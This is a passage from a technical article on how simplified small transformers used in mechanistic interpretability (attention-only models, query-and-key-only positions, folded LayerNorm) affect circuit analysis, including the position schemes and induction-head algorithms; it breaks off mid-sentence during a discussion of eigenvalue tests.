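# Architectural simplifications in small transformers built for interpretability, and what they do to the analysis

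## The simplified models and what they change

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained neural network's weights, what computation the network performs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and today's language models. Large transformers are hard to analyse (GPT-3 has 96 layers), so researchers also train and study very small ones. Many of these small models differ from GPT-2 in design as well as size, because researchers changed or removed parts that would have complicated the analysis.

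*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, reverse-engineered transformers of at most two layers. The models were trained without one of the two standard layer types and with an unusual way of supplying word order, and the paper's equations also omit normalisation and biases. The training choices change the model itself, whereas the omissions from the equations change only how it is described. Neel Nanda later released small models of his own, which he trained partly on computer code.

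### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. At each position, the model outputs one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

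The token embedding W_E is a matrix with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The vector for the token at a given position is the initial value of the residual stream there. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. The unembedding matrix W_U maps this sum to logits. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each term contributed.

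Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the residual vector x_i at the current position i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector x_j at each position j up to and including i by W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key is an attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights A_ij that add up to one. Standard code divides each score by the square root of the head's size before the softmax, but Elhage and colleagues leave this constant out of their formulas. The head then multiplies each x_j by W_V to get a value, averages the values with weights A_ij, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

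The score between two positions is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key matrices affect it only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_O and W_V likewise matter only through their product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves once it attends. This separation can cause errors. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit's effect depends only on the source token "keep", whichever word the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

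A standard transformer alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix to get its neurons' inputs, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream.

Before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the unembedding, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which does the following to a residual vector x:

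LayerNorm(x) = w ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + b

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and w and b are learned. The scale factor, std(x), is the standard deviation of the coordinates of x, so it differs from token to token. RMSNorm is a variant that skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square. A bias, such as b, is a learned constant added to the output of a layer or a matrix multiplication.

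Nothing described so far depends on word order, except the rule that a head can attend only backwards. GPT-2 uses standard positional embeddings, where the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding at the start, and the vector stays in the residual stream from then on. With query-and-key-only (shortformer-style) positions, the model adds the position vector just before it computes queries and keys, so the residual stream never contains it. Rotary positions also add nothing to the residual stream. Instead, the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

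Induction heads recur throughout the literature on small models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit. If an article has already mentioned Michael Jordan, for example, the model will assign a high probability to "Jordan" after the next "Michael".

Everything simplified in the small models serves one algebraic aim, which a one-layer example makes plain. Take a model with attention heads only, no normalisation, no biases and no position vectors in the residual stream. Write t_i for the vector that has a 1 at the entry for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. The logits at position i are then

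logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W^h_OV W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. The first term links the current token directly to the next one and mostly captures which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each remaining term is the effect of one head attending to one token. The matrices W_U W_E and W_U W^h_OV W_E have a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, so a researcher can look up in them which token promotes which. There are limits to how far this takes anyone. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 each matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare their grasp of such a model to understanding a giant linear regression: no mystery remains about the algorithm, but nobody can hold the contents in mind.

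Restoring the missing parts complicates the formula to different degrees. Position vectors in the residual stream add terms in which heads move position information along with token information. Biases add constants. LayerNorm divides by a different number at each position. An MLP layer stops the expansion at its neurons, because a nonlinear function of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the function's values.

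### Built in, rewritten or approximated

Researchers have to decide before training whether to add position information only to the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues added sinusoidal position vectors, whose coordinates follow sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, immediately before multiplying by W_Q and W_K, and trained all their models' weights with this scheme. GPT-2 can't be converted algebraically into a model of this type after training, because its later layers may have come to rely on the position vectors in the residual stream. Testing whether a result holds under the other scheme therefore requires training or examining a model that uses it.

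Folding the learned parts of LayerNorm into neighbouring weights is an exact rewriting. If the next operation after LayerNorm multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias c, then writing z for the centred and scaled vector gives

W(w ⊙ z + b) + c = (W diag(w)) z + (W b + c)

and the right-hand side has the same form as a matrix with a bias. The notes of TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for this kind of analysis, present this in *further comments* as computationally equivalent to the original, and the library does it by default whenever it loads a pretrained model. Here the evidence that a result carries over is a proof, plus a check that the two versions give the same logits up to rounding.

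The scale factor can't be handled that way, so researchers commonly approximate it by treating it as a constant or leaving it out. For example, *further comments* gives a formula that computes the input to MLP neurons directly from the residual stream, with no LayerNorm in between. The notes call this mistake an acceptable approximation that folding can improve on. The model still runs with its true scale factors, but the explanation may be wrong, and researchers have to measure the size of the error on real text.

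Elhage and colleagues trained the Anthropic models with LayerNorm, which the models apply every time a layer reads from the residual stream, but left it out of their equations. They argue that everything except the division can go into adjacent weights, and they treat the division as a variable reweighting of the terms. This simplification is the easiest to misread, because the main text says that it ignores layer normalisation, which could suggest that the models had none. The equations describe a small model with LayerNorm, up to a scale at each position, so the work doesn't support the claim that induction heads form in a small model without LayerNorm.

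Researchers may describe a model as "without biases" because it was trained without them, because they moved the biases elsewhere by exact algebra, or because their analysis ignores them. Elhage and colleagues write that they do not consider biases, and justify this with an exact rewriting in which the residual stream gets an extra coordinate that always equals one, so that a bias becomes an ordinary column of weights. They do not say whether the models they trained had biases.

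They rank the simplifications by size, calling the removal of MLP layers very substantive and the treatment of biases and LayerNorm more superficial. They leave the position scheme out of this ranking and give its details only in the technical appendix, although it is one of the choices that altered the trained weights.

Removing the MLP layers is the largest simplification. In GPT-2 small, each layer has about 2.4 million attention weights and 4.7 million MLP weights, and Elhage and colleagues put the MLP share of a standard transformer's parameters at two-thirds. Without studying MLPs, they expected to understand even less of a normal model than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. They left MLPs out partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on vision networks had not met, and that they could treat elegantly in isolation. They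 had also made little progress on MLPs. They could rarely form hypotheses about what individual neurons did, except for neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called the omission a major weakness of the work, but argued that attention was worth studying alone because larger models also contain circuits made only of heads and embeddings, including induction heads.

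### The model suites

The Anthropic models of 2021 have zero, one or two attention layers. They typically have 12 heads of size 64, which makes the residual stream 768 wide, the same as in GPT-2 small. One model has 32 heads of size 128 and a width of 4,096. The context is 2,048 tokens, twice that of GPT-2, so the models are small mainly in depth. The zero-layer model can only predict the next token from the current one. One layer adds heads that each link a single earlier token to the prediction. A second layer lets heads use the output of earlier heads, and induction heads in these models depend on this. Every text also starts with a special token, and an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token attends to that special token and does nothing.

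Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* describes twelve models that he trained in imitation of the 2021 work. They have one to four layers and a residual stream 512 wide. At each depth there is an attention-only model, one with GELU MLP layers, and one with MLP layers that use SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. He trained all twelve on the same 22 billion tokens, four-fifths web text and one-fifth Python code.

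This suite is more useful for comparisons than the 2021 models. Nanda gave the three models of each depth the same weight initialisation and the same order of training data, so that differences between the two-layer GELU and SoLU models, for example, come from the activation function and not from chance. He also saved about 200 checkpoints of each model during training, which lets researchers look for when a circuit appears. He trained all of the models with a beginning-of-sequence token and warns that they will probably break on inputs without one. A separate series of SoLU models, trained on the same data mixture, has 6 to 12 layers and up to 340 million parameters, the size of GPT-2 Medium.

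A two-layer demonstration model with shortformer-style positions is also used for teaching. Its weights are probably in the file *attn_only_2L_half / attn_only_2L_half.pth*, published by Callum McDougall, who wrote the tutorial that the TransformerLens notebook recommends to beginners. The file name indicates two layers and no MLPs. The download page gives a size of 184 megabytes but no architecture, so it is unconfirmed whether this file uses shortformer-style positions.

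### Positions, normalisation and biases, model by model

The TransformerLens overview of Nanda's twelve models lists their depth, width, activation function and data, but omits positions, normalisation and biases, the details that matter most here. Neither the two-layer attention-only model, *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, nor the one-layer SoLU model, *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code*, has a model card, the short document in which developers normally describe a release. Even so, Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, counted 23,007 downloads of the SoLU model in a single month.

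We cannot safely assume that one setting holds for the whole suite. TransformerLens' configuration code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py*, 2026) has a switch that replaces the LayerNorm before the unembedding with RMSNorm. In a comment there, Nanda explains that the switch exists only because of a bug in his original SoLU code, so some SoLU models probably end in a different normalisation from their attention-only or GELU counterparts. The same file lists SoLU only in a version with its own LayerNorm inside the MLP layer, which would be another difference between models of equal depth.

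In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the standard position option sets the initial residual stream to the token embedding plus the position vector. The shortformer option sets it to the token embedding alone and passes the position vector along separately. This is close to the Anthropic scheme but not identical, because the library's shortformer vectors are learned and it does not support sinusoidal ones.

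Inspecting a loaded model can also give a wrong picture of its original architecture. When TransformerLens loads GPT-2 small, the parameter list shows no LayerNorm weights, because the library has folded them into other parameters. The list also includes a logit bias with 50,257 entries. GPT-2 had no such bias in training; it comes from folding in the bias of the final LayerNorm. The biases on queries, keys, values, attention outputs and both steps of the MLP layers are part of GPT-2's original design, though folding changes their values.

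GPT-2 is now an old standard. Among open-weight models of 2025, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 both use rotary positions, according to the configuration notes in TransformerLens. Gemma 3 uses different rotation speeds in its local and global attention layers; in the local layers, a head can attend only a limited distance back. OLMo 3 rescales its rotations using a method called YaRN. In this respect, the Anthropic models of 2021 resemble current models more than GPT-2 does, since neither they nor the rotary models put position vectors into the residual stream. In normalisation, however, Gemma 3 is further from the 2021 models than GPT-2 is. It applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys, so an attention score depends on two further scale factors that neither GPT-2 nor the 2021 equations contain. The QK circuit as a plain product of two matrices therefore no longer determines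 the score.

In the table, "not stated" means that the documents cited above give no value. The model's own configuration file may well do so.

| Model | Layers and size | MLP layers | Positions | Normalisation | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2021 (Elhage and colleagues) | 0–2 layers; typically 12 heads of 64; context 2,048 | none | sinusoidal, queries and keys only | LayerNorm | not stated |
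| Nanda, attention-only | 1–4 layers; width 512 | none | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Nanda, GELU | 1–4 layers; width 512 | GELU | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Nanda, SoLU | 1–4 layers; width 512 | SoLU | not stated | not stated; final one possibly RMSNorm | not stated |
| Teaching model (McDougall) | 2 layers, from the file name | none, from the file name | probably shortformer-style; unconfirmed | not stated | not stated |
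| GPT-2 small | 12 layers; width 768; 12 heads of 64; context 1,024 | GELU, 3,072 neurons per layer | standard, learned | LayerNorm | in attention and MLP layers |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | several sizes | yes | rotary | RMSNorm on queries and keys; main normalisation not stated | not stated |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | several sizes | yes | rotary, with YaRN | not stated | not stated |

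## Adding position only to queries and keys

Adding position vectors only to queries and keys began as a way to save computation. In *Shortformer*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) wanted language models to reuse vectors they had already computed. A transformer processes a long text in pieces of fixed length, and the tokens near the start of each piece have few earlier tokens to attend to. Starting each piece one token after the previous one fixes this, but the model then has to reprocess almost every token at each step. Their baseline, a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, processed only 5 tokens a second this way, against 14,700 when the pieces didn't overlap. A faster fix is to store the vectors from the previous piece and let tokens in the next piece attend to them.

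Standard positional embeddings get in the way. A token from the end of one piece has to count as a token near the start of the next window, but its stored vector still includes the vector for its old position. An earlier model, Transformer-XL, avoided the problem with relative positions, which slowed inference by 22 per cent and needed 26 per cent more parameters when Press and colleagues measured its public code. They instead left the token embeddings X alone and added the position vectors P at every layer, at the point where attention begins:

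query input = X + P, key input = X + P, value input = X

Position-infused attention adds position vectors to the queries and keys but not to the values. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so it contains no position vector either. The model can therefore store the output and reuse it at a different position.

The method was tested on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. Performance was measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

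| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Baseline, position vectors added to the token embeddings | 18.65 |
| Position-infused attention, no stored vectors | 19.35 |
| Stored vectors, position vectors added to the token embeddings | 41.59 |
| Position-infused attention with stored vectors | 17.85 |
| The same, with shorter pieces in the first half of training | 17.47 |

The result without the stored vectors is the most relevant to interpretability, because a small model that processes each text on its own uses only the position scheme. In this experiment, that change alone raised perplexity by 0.7, to 19.35, which is almost three times the baseline's standard deviation of 0.24. Press and colleagues tested one fairly large model on one dataset, so the increase in a two-layer model could be quite different.

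The improvement to 17.85 is also smaller than it looks, since the baseline reaches 17.92 with a moving window. The method's main benefit was speed, as the version with stored vectors generated 46 tokens a second instead of 5 and trained 55 per cent faster.

### Where the position vector enters

The interpretability variant keeps the same division. For a residual vector x_i at position i and a position vector p_i, an attention head computes

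query_i = W_Q(x_i + p_i), key_j = W_K(x_j + p_j), value_j = W_V x_j

and the MLP layers, if the model has any, also read x alone. The model code of TransformerLens passes the same set of vectors p to every layer. A head in the last layer therefore gets position information as fresh as a head in the first. With standard positional embeddings, by contrast, a late head has to find the position vector among everything that earlier layers have added to the stream.

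These formulas omit normalisation, and the model can add p either before or after it. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), the attention code takes separate inputs for queries, keys and values and applies no LayerNorm to them. The surrounding layer code must therefore normalise the stream and add p before calling it. A comment there describes the combined input as the residual stream plus the position vectors, without mentioning normalisation. Elhage and colleagues add their vectors immediately before multiplying by W_Q and W_K. Taken literally, this puts the addition after LayerNorm.

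If the model adds p after LayerNorm rather than before it, the scale factor divides only the token information, and the purely positional part of an attention score is the same number in every text. This order also complicates folding, because LayerNorm's learned weights w multiply the centred and scaled vector z but not p. The query is then W_Q diag(w) z + W_Q p (plus a constant), so one folded matrix can no longer be applied to both parts unless p is rescaled separately for each layer.

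If the model adds p before LayerNorm, the scale factor depends on the sum x + p. A token with a large vector then shrinks the positional part of its own query or key, and the position vector also affects the size of the token part. GPT-2 always has this problem because its position vectors are in the stream. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near-ish the surface of a …*, found that the lengths of these vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions in three GPT-2 models. He suggested that near-constant lengths could help a model limit the interference. This makes sense because vectors of equal length would affect the scale factor in roughly the same way at every position.

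### Four terms in an attention score

Setting normalisation and biases aside, and writing W_QK for the product W_Qᵀ W_K, the score between positions i and j multiplies out to

(x_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + p_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK x_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j

The token–token term adjusts attention according to the current token and the earlier one, wherever the two occur. The token–position term lets the current token attend more to particular positions in the text, such as the beginning. The position–token term increases attention to certain tokens depending on the current position. The position–position term depends only on the two positions, and a head that always attends to the previous token relies mainly on it.

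Take a two-dimensional example in which the same token occurs twice, so that x_i = x_j = (1, 0), with position vectors p_i = (0, 1) and p_j = (0, 2) and with

W_QK = [[2, 1], [3, 0]]

The token–token term is the top-left entry, 2. The token–position term is the top-right entry times the 2 in p_j, which gives 2. The position–token term is 3 and the position–position term is 0, so the score is 2 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 7. Multiplying the sums directly also gives 7, since (1, 1) times W_QK is (5, 1), and the dot product of (5, 1) with (1, 2) is 7.

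A first-layer head in GPT-2 has the same four terms, because its residual vector is the token embedding plus the position vector, and its queries and keys are built from that sum. As Elhage and colleagues note, standard positional embeddings only require multiplying W_QK by the position vectors as well. The query-and-key-only scheme therefore doesn't simplify first-layer attention patterns.

Adding position only to queries and keys keeps it out of what the head moves. Suppose the OV circuit in the example copies its input unchanged. A head that attends fully to position j then writes (1, 0), the token alone, whereas with standard embeddings it writes (1, 2), the token mixed with its position. The logit formula for a one-layer model with standard embeddings therefore needs two extra kinds of term: W_U p_i for the direct effect of the current position, and A_ij W_U W_OV p_j for the positions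 that heads move. The query-and-key-only model has neither, so the large tables of which token promotes which describe everything a head can write.

The reduction in terms grows with depth. In a model with 12 heads per layer and standard embeddings, a second-layer query has 26 components: the token embedding, the position vector, and a token part and a position part from each first-layer head. With query-and-key-only positions, it has 14: the token embedding, one output from each first-layer head, and a newly added position vector. Keys have the same components as queries, so the full expansion of a score has 26 × 26 = 676 terms with standard embeddings and 14 × 14 = 196 with query-and-key-only positions. Most of these terms will be negligible in a trained model, but a researcher has to establish which ones. The extra terms in a model with standard embeddings also allow induction heads to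 form in another way.

### How a fixed matrix selects a relative offset

The position–position term contains one fixed matrix and two absolute positions, yet heads often need something relative, such as "the token before this one". Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote how sinusoidal vectors allow this. For a single frequency ω, let p_j = (cos ωj, sin ωj). Moving k positions along turns this vector through the angle ωk, whatever j was. Let R be the matrix that performs this rotation, so that R p_j = p_{j+k}. If W_QK acts as R on these two coordinates, then

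p_iᵀ R p_j = cos(ω(i − j − k))

which is largest at j = i − k. The head attends k tokens back from everywhere in the text.

One frequency isn't enough to single out an offset. If the vector turns 60 degrees per position and k is 1, the previous token gets a positional score of 1, while the current token and the token two back get 0.5. But the token seven back also gets 1, because the vectors repeat every six positions. Sinusoidal position vectors contain many frequencies, and with a suitable mixture their cosines all reach 1 together only at the intended offset. Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tend to have a few mainly positional heads, including one that attends to either the current or the previous token.

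The argument assumes that the position vectors are sinusoidal, or that a model learns to make them so. Learned vectors seem to be nearly sinusoidal. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* examines the learned vectors of a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens. The dot product between two position vectors falls as the positions move apart and then oscillates. The vectors form a helix when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. Adam Yedidia had earlier reported the same shape for GPT-2 in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the residual stream, so the helix doesn't show which scheme the two-layer model uses, but it suggests that attention benefits from this geometry under either scheme.

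Two positions break the pattern. The vector for position 0 has small negative dot products with its neighbours, while other nearby pairs have positive ones, possibly because a special token always occupied position 0 in training. The vector for position 1023, the last one, is near zero in the plot. The standard loss function in TransformerLens computes no loss at the final position, because the text contains no next token to predict, and no later position can attend to it. If Nanda trained the model with the same convention, the prediction loss never depended on that vector, which may explain why it is near zero.

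### Is the residual stream free of position?

When position is added only to queries and keys, the residual stream contains only token embeddings before the first attention layer, so it has no position information there. After that layer, the stream still contains no position vectors, but it can carry information about position. The attention weights depend on position, so a weighted sum of values can too, even when the values contain no position vectors. Press and colleagues make this point about their own method, whose outputs have no "explicit" position information.

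Because heads attend only backwards, a single head can produce a position signal without any position vectors. Suppose that every text begins with a special token, as in the Anthropic models, and that a head gives equal scores to every token it can attend to. At position i, counting the special token as position 1, the head attends to that token with weight 1/i. If its OV circuit writes a unit vector for the special token and nothing for other tokens, the head adds that vector to the residual stream, scaled to length 0.5 at position 2, 0.1 at position 10 and 0.01 at position 100. A later layer can recover position from the length, although position 101, at about 0.0099, is hard to tell from position 100.

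Nanda tried a harder case in *Real-Time Research Recording*, a video of himself doing an experiment. He trained a small transformer without positional embeddings to output the previous token at each position, which is impossible without some knowledge of order. A one-layer model can't do it, because rearranging the earlier tokens leaves its output at the current position unchanged. A two-layer model learned to recover the missing positions. This toy task rewards almost nothing except recovering order, so the result shows that two layers are enough to do it, but not that ordinary language models learn to.

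*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) covers ordinary language models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The models received no position vectors, but the researchers could still approximate each token's absolute position from the models' internal vectors. These models always had slightly higher perplexity than models given position information. The result did not extend to encoders, which attend in both directions and learn by filling in hidden words. The researchers conjecture that the position information comes from backwards-only attention. The equal-attention head fits this conjecture, because in an encoder it would give the special token weight 1/n at every position in a text of n tokens, so the weight would not indicate position.

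*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information to similarity between nearby embeddings. Averaging could produce this similarity. The averages of the first 100 and the first 101 token vectors share all but one token, so a head that averages over all preceding tokens will write similar vectors at neighbouring positions and less similar ones at distant positions.

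These experiments don't show how much of this happens in a model with query-and-key-only positions. The models they tested had to reconstruct position or do without it, whereas a query-and-key-only model receives position wherever it computes attention, so a second copy in the residual stream would be less useful. The copy might still help MLP layers, since they get no position vectors. I would therefore look for leaked position first in small models with MLPs, and expect less of it in attention-only ones.

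To check whether attention heads have added position information to the residual stream, a researcher can average the stream at each position over many texts. Before the first attention layer, the averages should be nearly identical, apart from the special token and any words that cluster at the start of documents. Any further differences after that layer measure how much position information the heads have added. The expansion into terms is still exact when this happens, and the researcher can trace the added information to particular heads.

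### Rotary positions change the matrix

Press, Smith and Lewis note in *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) that rotary positions, like position-infused attention, add nothing to the values. The OV circuit of a rotary model is therefore free of position vectors, like that of the small models. The QK circuit differs from theirs because rotary models rotate the queries and keys according to position instead of adding position vectors.

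The angles by which a rotary head turns its queries and keys are proportional to their positions, and in the dot product only the difference survives. If R_{j−i} stands for the remaining rotation, the score is

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K x_j

The matrix between the two residual vectors now depends on the distance between their positions, so the head has a different effective QK matrix for each distance. Jane Street's *Using group theory to explore positional encodings attention* gives the more general result that any position scheme acting linearly on queries and keys is equivalent to placing a square matrix between them.

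The product W_Qᵀ W_K can be misleading because it omits the rotation. Let W_Q and W_K both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let the rotation be 60 degrees per position. For two copies of a token with x = (1, 0), the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at distance one, −0.5 at distance two and −1 at distance three. The head therefore gives a negative score to a copy three tokens back, even though the product is the identity, which suggests a head that attends to copies of the current token.

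Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds. The speeds depend on a constant called the base, which TransformerLens lists as 10,000 for Gemma 3's local layers and 1 million for its global ones. In the usual formula, the fastest pair turns one radian per token. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns roughly one radian per 10,000 tokens, or about 6 degrees over 1,000 tokens. Because the slow pairs turn so little, one matrix may describe a head quite well if it matches tokens mainly through them, but a researcher has to check that for each head.

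*Train Short, Test Long* introduces ALiBi, which keeps position out of the residual stream without complicating the QK circuit. It subtracts a penalty m(i − j) from each attention score, where m is fixed for each head, and leaves the QK matrix unchanged.

| Scheme | First-layer score | Position vectors in the values | What describes the QK circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (x_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + p_j), with x the token embedding | yes | one matrix and the position vectors |
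| Query-and-key-only | the same | no | one matrix and the position vectors |
| Rotary | x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K x_j | no | a matrix for each distance |
| ALiBi | x_iᵀ W_QK x_j − m(i − j) | no | one matrix and a known penalty |

### Explaining attention scores in larger models

Recent work on large models also expands the attention score into terms, but with learned features in place of whole token and position vectors. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions. These directions are called features, and researchers try to label them. Substituting the sums into the score gives one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for a constant and for the part of the vector the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

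Kamath and colleagues applied this analysis to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side in about 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that token content matters to these heads, but the analysis ignores position. If a text mentions several aunts, the model ought to prefer the latest one, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

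Their formula describes attention without rotation. In a footnote, they note that rotary positions make the linear map depend on position, so that scores depend on information absent from the residual stream, and they expect the method to extend to such cases. Inserting the rotation R_{j−i} does give exact terms for any chosen pair of positions. But each list of important feature pairs then applies to only one distance, and a pair that dominates at distance 8 may contribute little at distance 80.

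*Positional kernels of attention heads* instead isolates the positional part of attention. It assumes that each head adds a fixed position vector to its keys. The softmax exponentiates scores, so the sum of a content score and a positional score becomes a product. The positional factor, or kernel, shows how attention would spread if all tokens matched equally well. The kernels are sharply local, slowly decaying or uniform, and they stay much the same from one query to another. This separation fails with rotary positions because the rotation is applied between query and key, so the effect of distance depends on both.

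As of May 2026, the QK property in TransformerLens returns the product of the query and key weights without rotation, even though the library rotates queries and keys when it runs a rotary model. For these models, the property gives the matrix that applies when a token attends to itself. To study attention to the previous token, a researcher has to insert the one-step rotation by hand. This is still not enough in OLMo 3, because the model first normalises the queries of all heads together, so each head's score depends on the size of the other heads' queries.

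## How the position scheme decides which induction heads can form

If each word in the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs" is one token and a special starting token occupies position 0, then "Mrs" is at positions 1 and 4, "Dursley" is at 2 and "saw" is at 3. An induction head should attend from position 4 to position 2 and raise the logit of "Dursley".

One head can't do this alone. Its score between positions 4 and 2 depends on the tokens "Mrs" and "Dursley" and on the two positions, but not on the word before "Dursley", which makes position 2 the right target. An earlier head has to supply that information, so induction heads need at least two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports none in its standard one-layer models. The earlier head can move either a token or a position, but it can move a position only if the residual stream contains one.

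### Matching the preceding token

In the K-composition algorithm, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token to the current position. At position 2 it writes "preceded by Mrs", and at position 3 "preceded by Dursley". It writes these in different residual stream directions from the token embeddings, so a later head can distinguish "preceded by Mrs" from "is Mrs".

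The induction head in the second layer builds its query at position 4 from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at position 2 matches. The head attends there, and its OV circuit reads the token at position 2 itself and raises the logit of "Dursley". If the previous-token head attends perfectly, the part of the score that does the matching is, for position j,

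x_4ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_OV^prev x_{j−1}

where the x vectors are token embeddings and W_OV^prev is the OV circuit of the previous-token head. At j = 2, both vectors are the embedding of "Mrs". The matrix between them has to give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, whichever token it is.

### Copying a position and moving it forward

The other algorithm, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, begins with a duplicate-token head in the first layer. At position 4, this head attends to the earlier "Mrs" and copies the position vector p_1 from there. The current token also matches itself, so something must lower the score of the head's own position. A second-layer head then uses p_1, shifted forward by one position, in its query, attends to the key that contains p_2, and copies "Dursley" from there. This is Q-composition, because the later head builds its query from an earlier head's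 output.

With sinusoidal position vectors, one fixed matrix can rotate each position's vector into the next position's vector. Suppose again that the vectors rotate by 60 degrees per position, so that p_j = (cos 60°j, sin 60°j), and let R be a 60-degree rotation. The score for position j is then (R p_1) · p_j = cos(60°(j − 2)).

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | Mrs | Dursley | saw | Mrs |
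| Score | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The same R would work if the earlier "Mrs" were at position 300, although a real head needs several frequencies because a single one repeats. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes one algorithm as matching token embeddings and the other as matching position embeddings.

### What query-and-key-only positions exclude

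With query-and-key-only positions, a duplicate-token head can still attend to the earlier "Mrs". But its value there is W_V x_1, so it writes W_OV x_1 at position 4, which encodes the word "Mrs" but not where the earlier "Mrs" occurred. If 50 more words came before the first "Mrs", the head would write the same vector. With standard positional embeddings, it would write W_OV(x_1 + p_1) in the short text and W_OV(x_1 + p_51) in the longer one. The lack of position information in the first-layer values prevents pointer arithmetic, even though the model adds position vectors to the second-layer keys.

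Elhage and colleagues note in their technical appendix that their position scheme rules out pointer arithmetic, and add that it does so without distorting the QK matrices as rotary positions do. Rotary models also keep position out of the values, so they can't use the plain form of pointer arithmetic either.

Pointer arithmetic is most firmly ruled out in two-layer models. A first-layer head's attention weights can vary with distance, which might make its output weaker when the match is far away, but that would indicate the match's position only roughly at most. In a deeper model, the first layer can leave traces of position in the residual stream, as described in the previous section, and a second-layer head could copy those traces for use in the third. The model would still have to learn to reconstruct position before it could use pointer arithmetic.

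### The evidence from 2021

Elhage and colleagues found the K-composition algorithm by reading the weights of one two-layer model. For every pair of a first-layer head h1 and a second-layer head h2, they calculated how strongly the keys of h2 depend on the directions that h1 writes to:

‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Transposing W_QK gives the corresponding score for queries. The average score of random matrices of the same shape was subtracted, since even unrelated matrices score slightly above zero. In the published diagram, one first-layer head had significant K-composition with several second-layer heads, and no other pair stood out. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back.

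A large composition score shows that one head's output can reach another head's keys, but not what the second head does with it. The researchers therefore ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The second-layer heads attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The model could not have been relying on familiar phrases, because a random sequence contains none.

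They also used eigenvalues to test the matrices for copying and matching. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the full OV matrix W_U W_OV W_E has mostly positive eigenvalues, groups of tokens tend to raise their own logits, as they should in a head that copies. The same test on the QK term that runs through the previous-token head shows whether identical tokens tend to match. All the induction heads were close to the maximum on both measures.

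The researchers asked themselves whether this was circular, because they had picked out the heads for their high K-composition in the first place. It isn't, since a large matrix product can just as well have negative eigenvalues. Their other caveat is more serious: positive eigenvalues indicate copying on average, not for each token. The matrix

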